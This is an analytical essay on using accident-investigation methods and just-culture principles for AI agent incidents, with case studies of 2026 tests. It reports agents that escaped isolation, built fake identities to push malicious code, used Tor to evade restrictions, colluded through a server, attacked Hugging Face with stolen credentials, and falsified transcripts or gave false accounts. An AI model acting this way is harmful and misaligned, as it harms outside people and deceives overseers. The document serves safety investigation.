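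Above the company, federal guidance gave no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and the NTSB judged Arizona's oversight of testing insufficient. Stanton and colleagues add that Uber had first planned to test in California, where regulators revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state. An AcciMap includes this encouragement in Arizona's contribution to the accident, whereas a control structure includes only the missing regulation.

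The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed failings by the company and the state as contributing factors. An AcciMap shows the same facts without that ranking. Green recounts in *Death By Uber 1* that prosecutors charged the operator, while Uber escaped liability.

### Eight methods applied to one collision

Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe collision with eight methods to find one suitable for a British road investigation body.

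| Method | What it brought out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 39 decisions, actions and events, from absent international standards to the operator's late swerve | Gradual drift towards danger; the reasons behind decisions |
| CAST | Flaws at every level, including Volvo's consent to the disabling of its braking system | Relationships that are not hierarchical |
| HFACS, a classification of human and organisational causes | Too many tasks for one operator; no search for risky behaviour in the test programme | Government and regulators |
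| Fault tree, which works back from an event to the conditions for it | Three conditions that coincided: the pedestrian's crossing, the disabled brakes and the late intervention | Interactions between causes |
| Bow-tie, which sets threats against defences | The defence that should have stopped each threat | Policy and regulation |
| STEP, a timeline with a row for each actor | The order of events | Management, regulators and government |
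| FRAM, which looks for ordinary variation that combines badly | 7 of 13 functions that did not behave as safety required | Government and regulators |
| EAST, which maps tasks, information and social links | Breakdowns in all three networks; the car did not monitor the operator's alertness | One of the six levels |

They recommended AcciMap, but the way they compared the methods favoured it. They acknowledge that two of their four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen's own theory, and they rated the methods' ease of use themselves. For most of the methods, they also found little evidence on whether different analysts would reach the same results.

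A larger problem is that the study predates the final NTSB report and relied on a short preliminary one and news coverage. It reported that the car identified the pedestrian at the third attempt and called for emergency braking that engineers had disabled. According to the final report, the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's own software suppressed the braking. The study described the road as unlit and recommended better lighting, but NTSB investigators found that the street lights were sufficient for the operator to have seen her. These errors appeared in all eight analyses because each method organised the facts it was given.

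Young (2024), in *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation*, calls such retrospective AcciMaps "self-fulfilling" because they usually rely on the original investigation's report. A method should be judged by whether it leads investigators to better evidence while the inquiry is still open. There is little experience of using AcciMap this way, since according to Young most investigators seem to prefer familiar methods such as fault trees and STEP.

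### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions that agents directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

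In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. It also used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, AISI's security team noticed the Tor traffic and stopped every run within an hour.

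AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, whereas the internet connection in Anthropic's test of the same model was a mistake. Such access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI does not sort the causes it identifies by level, but most of them fit naturally on an AcciMap.

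| Level | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Government | None stated |
| Regulators and associations | No rule or standard mentioned; open internet access and disabled safeguards were common practice among testers |
| Company management | AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved; developers let it disable their safeguards |
| Technical and operational management | Nobody monitored the runs live; some task prompts were misconfigured; no instruction ruled out deceiving people or misusing the internet |
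| People and agents at work | Agents persisted with a hard task by unsanctioned means; a maintainer refused the malicious code; security staff stopped the runs |
| Equipment and surroundings | An open connection to the internet; models running without their usual cyber safeguards |

The top row is empty because AISI's account of the causes goes no higher than its own management. Since AISI is part of a government department, an outside investigator would want to know who approved its testing practices and what resources it had for monitoring. AISI's remedies also apply mostly to the two middle levels. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, watch runs as they happen and check that tasks are solvable. An investigator using AcciMap would also look for recommendations to the developers and the government.

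Some of the causal links are stronger than others. Without AISI's old judgement about risk, the connection would probably have been closed, and no agent could have reached GitHub without it. The link from the misconfigured prompts is weaker. In some runs they led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, which may be why it went out of scope. But agents also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed. An AcciMap draws both links as the same kind of arrow, so investigators have to explain the difference in the text, ideally after rerunning the agent with a corrected prompt.

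The maintainer who refused the code also belongs on the map. An AcciMap normally shows what contributed to an accident, but Young argues that investigators should also learn from the actions that prevented one. Adding the refusal at the end of the chain that leads to the malicious code shows where the attack stopped. It also shows that AISI did not stop it there, since the maintainer had no connection to the test and was applying ordinary caution. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

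### Equipment or actor

The table above lists the agents on the same level as the maintainer. An analyst could equally have put them at the bottom, with the equipment. Analysts have to make this choice early because each actor has only one place on the Actor Map.

Stanton and colleagues' analysis of the Tempe crash treats the automated system as equipment, so it attributes no unsafe act to the car, even though the car was driving. They used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which comes from aviation and sorts causes into organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. They put the car's misclassification of the pedestrian under preconditions, as part of the "technological environment", next to the disabled Volvo brakes. The unsafe acts they listed were all human: the pedestrian's crossing, the operator's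 loss of awareness and her alleged use of the phone.

For that car, the analyst's choice not to place the system among the actors is defensible. Engineers had decided in advance that the system would wait a second before braking, so the useful questions are about their design. Treating the system as an actor would have suggested that it decided to wait while on the road, when it was following a rule written months earlier.

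An AcciMap that shows the Mythos 5 agent only as equipment leaves out a series of choices the agent made. Nobody had written a rule telling it to invent people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another GitHub user flagged the code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, then replaced the harmful part with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. The agent could have stopped when the user flagged the code, and investigators can restart it from that point to learn how often it stops.

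Placing the agent only among the actors has the opposite fault. It can lead readers to stop at "agent error", and it leaves out the people who trained the model and decided what it could reach. It also hides how often the behaviour occurs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. A single box marked "the agent" merges the nine Mythos 5 instances and doesn't show that the tendency may belong to the model. The instances still need separate boxes, because one of them left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

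An AI agent can appear on several levels of an AcciMap, because the boxes hold decisions and events. An instance's choices belong with the actions of the people at work. The model version, its tools and its permissions belong with the equipment, and the developer's decisions about training belong with company management. An arrow from training to the instance's choice is a claim that investigators have to support, for example by checking whether other models behave the same way in the same test.

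### Categories of cause for agents

AcciMap has no standard list of causes, so investigators cannot easily combine many maps to find patterns. A standard list helps little if it is too coarse. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. One resulted from another road user's unexpected braking and the other from a misidentified stop sign, but a general database could file both as collisions with the same technical cause.

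Their own framework of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors is more specific. It divides cognitive errors into errors of observation, understanding, decision and action. Suppose an agent is adding payments to a website. Overlooking code that already does part of the job would be an error of observation. Failing to realise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly would be an error of understanding. Building its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists would be an error of decision, and leaving out the code that handles failed payments would be an error of action.

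The framework takes its basic structure from HFACS and similar methods, which explain an error by the conditions behind it. Ezell and colleagues attribute cognitive errors to system and contextual factors. These categories can overlap. For example, a badly specified reward in training is a system factor, but it also encodes a goal that comes from the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category helps them find a remedy.

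The framework has no equivalent to the upper half of HFACS, which covers organisational influences and supervision. In the AISI incident, the misconfigured prompts and the open connection count as contextual factors, since they concern the agent's task and tools. But there is no category for managers who are slow to revisit a judgement about risk, or for the lack of live monitoring. Investigators can use the framework to describe the lower levels of an AcciMap in detail, but they still need the map for the upper ones.

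The other is the distinction HFACS makes between two kinds of unsafe act, errors and violations. After its first report, AISI (2026) examined how the model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended and respects limits) had contributed to the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the model in simulated replicas of the evaluation. It often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications, which could look like an error of understanding. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

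Ezell and colleagues would probably call this an error of decision-making, because they count undesirable goals, such as manipulating a customer, as cognitive errors. That label is misleading if readers take it to mean that better information would have prevented the attack. "Violation" is closer, but it implies a known rule, and AISI had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. Investigators can avoid the dispute by separately recording the agent's instructions, what it said about the harm and what it did.

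Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. This suggests that part of the cause lies higher on the map than Anthropic's training decisions, in methods or assumptions that several companies share.

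## Just culture when one of the crew is an AI

Employers and courts usually treat violations more harshly than errors, so the distinction also matters to the person who committed the unsafe act. Just culture is a policy of sanctioning recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest errors, so that people will report their errors. Safety specialists developed it for people, who can lose a job, a licence or their freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, but training rewards some of its behaviour and discourages the rest. When it causes an accident, its human colleagues and its developer can still face punishment.

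### The argument for just culture

The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea of just culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He described an atmosphere of trust in which people feel free to share safety information but also know where the organisation draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) quotes the definition in European Union law, under which front-line staff and others are not punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

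The argument behind the policy has four steps:

1. People who expect punishment for an error hide it if they can.
2. An organisation cannot learn from an error that stays hidden.
3. It should therefore leave honest errors unpunished.
4. It should still punish recklessness and deliberate harm, which are rare and which an amnesty would excuse.

Reason thought a no-blame policy unworkable, because a few unsafe acts are outrageous and staff would lose faith in a system that left them unpunished. The Just Culture Manifesto, which appears in *Just Culture…Revisited*, a 2023 issue of HindSight magazine, similarly holds that only a very small proportion of human actions should concern the criminal law. In the same issue, the Romanian air traffic provider ROMATSA argues that people's trust in a reporting system depends on how the organisation decides who is accountable for what they disclose. One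 punishment that staff consider unfair could stop many of them from reporting.

Dekker's *Just Culture* (2007) questions whether the line between honest error and recklessness can be found in the act itself. The same lapse may look forgivable when nothing happens and negligent when someone dies. Dekker finds it more useful to ask who has the authority to draw the line. Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, point out that "gross negligence" and the other exclusions in the European definition are regulators' terms and do not come from the study of human performance.

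### Expected penalties and concealment

People's fear of blame is hard to remove. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* reports that some participants in aviation safety surveys remain cautious about answering, even though the surveys are anonymous and confidential.

The same pattern can appear in an agent that feels no fear. Suppose reinforcement learning gives an agent 1 point for a task it seems to have completed, 0 for an honest report of failure, and −1 for a concealed failure that the grader catches. If the grader catches one concealed failure in five, concealment earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, and honesty earns nothing. Training will then tend to make honest reports rarer. The developer can reverse the incentive by catching more than half of concealed failures or by awarding more than 0.6 points for an honest report. Harsher penalties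 for concealment would also help, but a penalty for failure would make matters worse if it applied only to agents that admitted failing.

Agents can also respond to a penalty they only expect. In July 2026, OpenAI ran thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes without exploiting any flaws.

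The agents did not just submit the codes, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The agents called one of their number "poisoned" if it had already seen its code, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Many then researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified material, all of it on a small scale. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

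This is good evidence that an expected penalty can lead agents to conceal what they did. It is weaker evidence for just culture, since the agents were hiding cheating, which a just culture would also sanction. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which is more relevant here. They might have had less reason to cheat if reporting that the task was broken had counted as a good result.

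Anthropic found a smaller effect when it paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked about possible harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers when asked an ordinary question, and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note that operators would not read. Human reporting schemes promise confidentiality for much the same reason. But neither version of the question mentioned a penalty, so the result shows only that the supposed audience affected the answer. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents, so agents do not always hide what they have done.

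### Errors that remain in the record

If a pilot keeps quiet about a mistake, others may never find out about it. But an agent's mistake normally stays in its transcript, so an organisation can in principle learn from it without the agent's help.

In practice, someone has to find the incident. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, because it left out some tests that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out for signs of internet access, and the company found no other case as serious. Few organisations could afford a search on that scale, and an organisation can't search transcripts it has deleted.

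Investigators are therefore more likely to uncover an error hidden by an agent than one hidden by a person, but disclosure still saves time. An agent that says "I may have reached a system outside the exercise" tells its operator which transcript to read, possibly early enough to limit the damage.

### A way to stop without penalty

Anthropic came close to testing a just culture for agents when it reran the incident in which its internal research model lost its target and attacked outsiders. For the reruns, it added an instruction telling the model that it could end the task with a specific command, without penalty, if it believed that a failure in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid justification. The model quit within four turns in every run that restarted from the point where it discovered that the target was gone. In runs that restarted later, when it was debating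 whether the internet it had reached was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

These results suggest that much of the harm could have been avoided without changing the model. They do not show that the promise of no penalty made the difference, because the new instruction also gave the model a command for quitting and told it that quitting was acceptable, and Anthropic reports no run with the command but without the promise. Anthropic mentions no promise of immunity for the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried eight times to abort its impossible task, so a working way to quit may be enough for some models.

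The figure may be lower at the later point for several reasons. By then the transcript showed the model carrying on for more than 100 further actions, and Anthropic found elsewhere that a model's own recent activity can outweigh an instruction. The model had also begun to persuade itself that the internet was a replica, which would have made stopping seem less urgent. Whatever the reason, an exit is most useful if the agent knows about it before the task goes wrong.

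The experiment also measured quitting rather than disclosure, and an agent can quit without mentioning the damage it has already done. The promise existed only in the prompt. If a developer made the same promise during training but kept giving low scores to agents that quit, the model could learn to disregard it, much as staff stop believing in a reporting policy after a colleague loses their job.

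The usual objection to a no-blame policy is that people will abuse it, and an AI agent that can give up without penalty may do the same. In 18.6% of the episodes of biased reasoning that Anthropic flagged in Mythos 5's training, the model made up an excuse to give up. In one, it reconsidered whether a task was impossible and then declared that it was. Anthropic left tasks that rewarded accepting failure out of the released version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, though it no longer thinks they were a particular cause of laziness. The released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Requiring an agent to justify quitting is a sensible safeguard, provided that someone checks whether the task really was impossible.

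### Honest error and recklessness in an agent

The rule that honest errors should go unpunished is difficult to apply to an AI agent, because the low score that punishes an error in training is also what corrects it. An airline can retrain a pilot without disciplining them, but a developer that never lowered the score for an honest error could not train the agent to stop making it. The developer can, however, score the error and its disclosure separately, so that the agent gains nothing by failing to report the error. Developers who train models to confess rely on this separation.

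The European definition of just culture protects actions that are commensurate with a person's experience and training. Almost everything an agent does reflects its training, so the definition, read literally, would excuse nearly any agent and direct attention to the people who trained it. Investigators may be right to look there, but the definition doesn't help them decide whether a particular action was a reasonable mistake.

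Reason's substitution test is a more practical method. Investigators ask whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense. Investigators can only imagine this substitution for a person, or at best survey colleagues, but they can actually put a different model in an agent's position.

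Anthropic ran the substitution test with nine models, restarting the transcripts just before each harmful step. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing a malicious package, it held back in about 23% of reruns. Every other model held back more than half the time, and two did so every time, so Mythos 5 clearly fails the test. The internal research model does better on the test. It almost never held back at the point where it began to attack its target's neighbours, but neither did two of the other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5. The circumstances, or some feature of training that the models share, explain more of what happened in this case.

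The comparison is imperfect, because each substitute had to continue from another model's earlier decisions. All nine models also came from one company, so they may share bad habits. Even so, the comparison gives investigators a better basis for calling behavior reckless than the wording of a transcript does. Nobody needs to punish the instance, which has already ended. The developer can use the finding to decide whether to correct one model or re-examine how it trains all of them.

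### Colleagues who follow or override an agent

Baumgartner and Malakis ask who is to blame if something goes wrong after an AI assistant gives a controller a peculiar suggestion. They are concerned that the controller cannot inspect the assistant's reasoning, and that controllers (in 2023) received no formal training in AI or its limitations. If an organisation has not trained its controllers to work with AI, then whatever they do with its advice is commensurate with their training, and it will be hard to blame them. Baumgartner and Malakis conclude that responsibility moves towards the organisation and that the definition of just culture may need revision.

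Suppose the assistant recommends that an aircraft descend, the controller gives the instruction, and the aircraft comes dangerously close to another. On Baumgartner and Malakis's reasoning, the controller is largely protected. That seems right if the conflict was invisible to the controller or there was no time to check, but wrong if the screen plainly showed a second aircraft in the way, since the controller was trained to spot that and needed no knowledge of neural networks to do so.

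Baumgartner and Malakis ask whether controllers should understand concepts such as overfitting and the choice of hyperparameters, and suspect that most would need a great deal of teaching. Such training may not be the best remedy, because a controller with seconds to decide would gain more from knowing the kinds of traffic in which the assistant tends to be wrong. The organisation can collect that information more easily than any individual, which supports Baumgartner and Malakis's conclusion about where responsibility lies.

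Now suppose that the assistant correctly recommends keeping the aircraft at its present height, and the controller overrides it. This looks worse in hindsight because the log shows the right answer and when the controller rejected it, whereas investigators normally have to imagine what a person could have done instead. The European definition still handles this case more easily, because the controller relied on professional judgement, as they were trained to do, and the organisation kept a human in the job so that someone could overrule the assistant.

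Whether a controller can fairly be blamed for rejecting the assistant's advice depends on how reliable that advice was at the time. If four in ten of the assistant's unusual suggestions are wrong, a controller who questions them will sometimes reject a good one, and punishing that mistake would discourage the overrides that catch the bad ones. If only one in a thousand is wrong, an override needs a better reason, but a mistaken override would still be an honest error if the organisation had never told its controllers the figure.

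An organisation that judges controllers by the outcome will probably teach its staff to follow the assistant, because a controller who follows bad advice can share the blame with the supplier, while one who overrides good advice bears it alone. Staff would have reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and the organisation would lose its best source of information about where the assistant fails. Kirwan objects to developers who say that the human remains in charge when their product heavily influences that human, and the same objection would apply to employers.

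### The Tempe prosecution

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a crash, which protects the technology and its makers. The operator may have had little control over what the system did. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

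The prosecution that followed the Uber test car's fatal collision in Tempe is an example. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

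The case fits Elish's argument only in part, because the operator could have braked if she had been watching the road. Many supporters of just culture would accept some sanction for streaming a television show while supervising a car in traffic, because doing so is a choice.

Elish's argument is stronger on the difference between how the operator and Uber were treated, because Uber's staffing and supervision had made the operator's lapse more dangerous. Investigators applying a substitution test would ask how many other operators had looked away for long periods, and they could have used Uber's videos to find out. If many had, her conviction would have done little to prevent another collision, because the next operator would have had the same monotonous job.

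The prosecution could also make operators less candid. Investigators in that case were able to check the operator's account against video and device records, so they did not depend on it. They will have less evidence when the important facts are what a person thought of an agent's advice and why they accepted it. If operators expect to be the only ones prosecuted, those are the facts they are most likely to withhold.

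### Protecting a company's disclosures

A company may also hide errors that it expects to be punished for. METR acknowledges that when it investigated OpenAI, it was aware that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in after serious incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but its admission shows that protecting future disclosure can leave readers with a more guarded report.

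Disclosure also has benefits. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might never have searched for its own incidents, which some of the affected organisations had not noticed. Hugging Face, however, detected and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's own tests, KQED reports, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret.

The opposing worry is that leniency towards an agent can turn into leniency towards its maker. The explanation Anthropic gave in July and later withdrew was charitable to its models, and it also made their training look better than the September assessment did. A company could call any accident the agent's honest mistake, and since nobody can punish the agent, nobody would be accountable.

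California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes this objection. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as rejecting the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices, the return of money people lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

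OpenAI also faces a subpoena from Alabama (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026) and a suit from a public interest nonprofit (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). An OpenAI spokesperson said that California was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The company also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its notices to affected organisations.

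If other developers share the problem, suing one that published a detailed account could lead the others to publish less. But the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If that is true, the conduct looks more like gross negligence than honest error, and just culture would not protect it. If OpenAI misjudged a new risk in good faith, the suit would punish the kind of error that just culture is meant to protect. A court will have to decide which it was, and that answers Dekker's question about who draws the line in this case.

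The state also alleges concealment. Smalley reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to answer this way, which is consistent with the first step of the just culture argument. The policy still allows punishment for refusing to disclose, because its protection is meant to be given in exchange for candour.

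The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Just culture offers little guidance on who should pay, because it concerns what an organisation can learn from an accident. An airline may decide not to discipline a pilot and still owe the passengers compensation.

Aviation law suggests a way to keep both disclosure and liability. In the United States, nobody may use an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the airline remains liable and claimants can prove the facts by other means. A similar rule for AI could protect what a developer tells safety investigators without protecting the developer from liability for the accident. It could also make a case like California's harder to bring, since the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself.

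## The records an investigator needs

Legal protection may persuade a developer to talk, but investigators also need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. The most useful kind is a record, which a device or program makes automatically, such as the altitude stored in a flight recorder. A pilot's recollection of the altitude is an account, meaning a witness's own version of events. A faulty sensor or slow clock can make a record wrong, but nobody's memory or self-interest has shaped it.

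### Which parts of a transcript are records

A transcript includes the input that the scaffold gave the model, which shows what information the instance had. It also includes the instance's tool calls, which show what it requested but not whether the requests took effect. The results show what the tools returned, as long as the agent could not interfere with the tools or with the software that stores their output.

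An agent's written description of its own work is an account. METR found that one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code, with an innocuous but inaccurate description. The code is a record, and it contradicts the agent's account.

The chain of thought is both a record and an account. It records the text the model produced before it acted, but as an explanation of the action it is an account and may be inaccurate. When a long task fills the space available for input, some scaffolds have the model summarize its history. The summary is the model's account of its earlier work, but it is also the input for everything that follows, so investigators need both the summary and the text it replaced. In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent's answers about whether its surroundings were real shifted abruptly at one of these summaries.

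### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the information that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They match each item to the causes investigators can use it to test for: system factors, contextual factors or cognitive errors.

Activity logs record all inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold. The system prompt is evidence about system factors, while the user's request and any outside information are evidence about context. The model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and details such as times and identifiers are relevant to all three types of cause. Separate logs for each component help investigators locate a fault. For example, a coding agent might leave a bug in place because its scaffold passed on only some of the error messages. An investigator who had only the model's log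 would think the model had been careless, but comparing it with the scaffold's log would show that the missing messages never reached the model.

System documentation covers how the developer trained the model, what changed between versions and how the scaffold works. Investigators use it to test whether a recent update introduced the problem. To rerun the agent, they also need the model's settings, such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

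Tool information, which is evidence about context, includes what each tool could do, what access the agent had, the tool's state before and after, and any errors. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that usually looks up a customer's orders, but falls back on generic advice when a request limit blocks the search. Without the tool's error log, an investigator could wrongly attribute the generic advice to the agent's poor judgement.

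All three groups of records would help explain the loss of the backup, in which an agent deleted files because an out-of-date status page showed that the backup had finished. The activity log would show whether the page contained the word "complete" or the agent had invented it. The tool information would show that the page updated only once an hour. A change log might show that a recent version of the scaffold had started removing the time of the last update from the page, in which case the agent could not have noticed that the page was out of date.

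Records like these are better at ruling causes out than at confirming them. If a warning never reached the model, the model cannot have ignored it. If the warning did reach the model, the log doesn't show whether it affected the decision, so investigators have to turn to the agent's reasoning or to reruns.

### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

An airliner carries a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls. Both run without the crew's help and survive most crashes. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent device to continuously record sensor data and the machine's internal status. In 2022 they and two colleagues drafted an open standard for such recorders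 in social robots, covering sensor readings, movements and control decisions.

An AI agent is easier to record than a robot, because a robot's black box can only sample the physical world. The scaffold does not normally store the model's internal activity, but investigators who have the same model can recompute that activity almost exactly by running the model on the stored text. This is a strong reason to preserve the model as well as its output.

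Flight recorders also have weaknesses that a recorder for agents could share. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines aircraft that lost a door plug in January 2024 kept only the last two hours of sound, and overwrote its recording of the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Both recorders on a SilkAir flight stopped minutes before the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 1997. Indonesian investigators could not determine the cause, but the NTSB thought the evidence suggested that someone had intentionally disconnected the voice recorder. An agent that works with software may have more ways than a pilot to access its own recorder.

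### What to keep

The following list adapts the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues to accidents in which people and several agents share a task.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and a preserved copy of the model's weights (its trained numbers) | Whether an update introduced the fault; how often the model repeats the action | Developer |
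| System prompt and scaffold version, with change logs | Whether the instructions or the surrounding software misled the model | Developer or deploying company |
| Full input at every step, including the text before and after any summary | What the instance knew when it acted | Scaffold, running outside the agent's own machine |
| Tool calls, with times and results | What took effect, and in what order | Service that received the call |
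| Permissions, with separate credentials for each instance | What an instance could do, and which instance did it | Access-control system |
| Human approvals and interventions, with what the person saw | Whether the person had a real chance to judge the action | Approval software and on-call logs |
| Messages between agents | Where an agent got its information and instructions | Server that carried the messages |
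| Starts, stops and resets, with reasons | Whether an agent stopped or something stopped it | System that runs the agents |

Times should come from the service that received the command, because a transcript shows when an agent sent a command, which may differ from when it ran. If a backup server's clock is two minutes ahead of the agent's, investigators who don't know about the difference can't reliably order events from the two logs that happened less than two minutes apart. The agent also can't alter the receiving service's log unless it breaks into that service.

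An approval is hard to interpret without a record of what the person saw on the screen when they gave it. A log entry of "approved" could mean that an engineer examined the full command or just clicked a button under a one-line summary written by the agent. Decisions not to intervene are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Users hold some of the evidence too, such as the accounts they let the agent use and the software on their machines. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share this voluntarily, as many software companies already do after a program crashes. Public web pages change, so investigators also need an archived copy of any instructions on them as they were when the agent read them.

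### The Hugging Face incident

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test of July 2026, agents were not permitted to access the internet and installed software through an internal server running Artifactory. About 1,200 agents used that server as an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

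OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events. Agents reached the internet on 8 July through flaws in Artifactory. On 10 July one of them found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posted them to the board. The next day agents began running commands on Hugging Face's production systems. They eventually downloaded four private code repositories. According to METR, Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

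Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence at first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used this log, with the help of AI, to reconstruct the timeline, trace the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. But it did not know whose agents had attacked it or which model they ran on. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the attack.

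An alert about a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems led its staff to discover the connection on 20 July. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The name of OpenAI's server and an outside storage account that the agents had used also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. These shared details let the companies match their records, which neither could have done alone.

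### What the records lacked

The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI's own chronology times many events to the minute, apparently from server logs. It puts the first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Much of the missing information therefore seems to have existed on the servers that received the commands, but nobody had linked it to the transcripts.

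Most of the transcripts also had small gaps. When an agent's software environment was reset to an earlier state, the agent's recent history could disappear from its transcript, although any messages it had posted remained on the board. Other transcripts ended early. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

Agents sent some messages outside the main board, through other parts of Artifactory, on outside services and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory, but this figure excludes the outside services. METR believes those services carried only a small share.

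More evidence turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that agents had left in public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the contents matched material from its own investigation, but it had not known about the links, which had been public for more than two months. The discovery mostly added detail to what was already known, but it also showed that a search of two companies' logs can miss a large store of evidence elsewhere.

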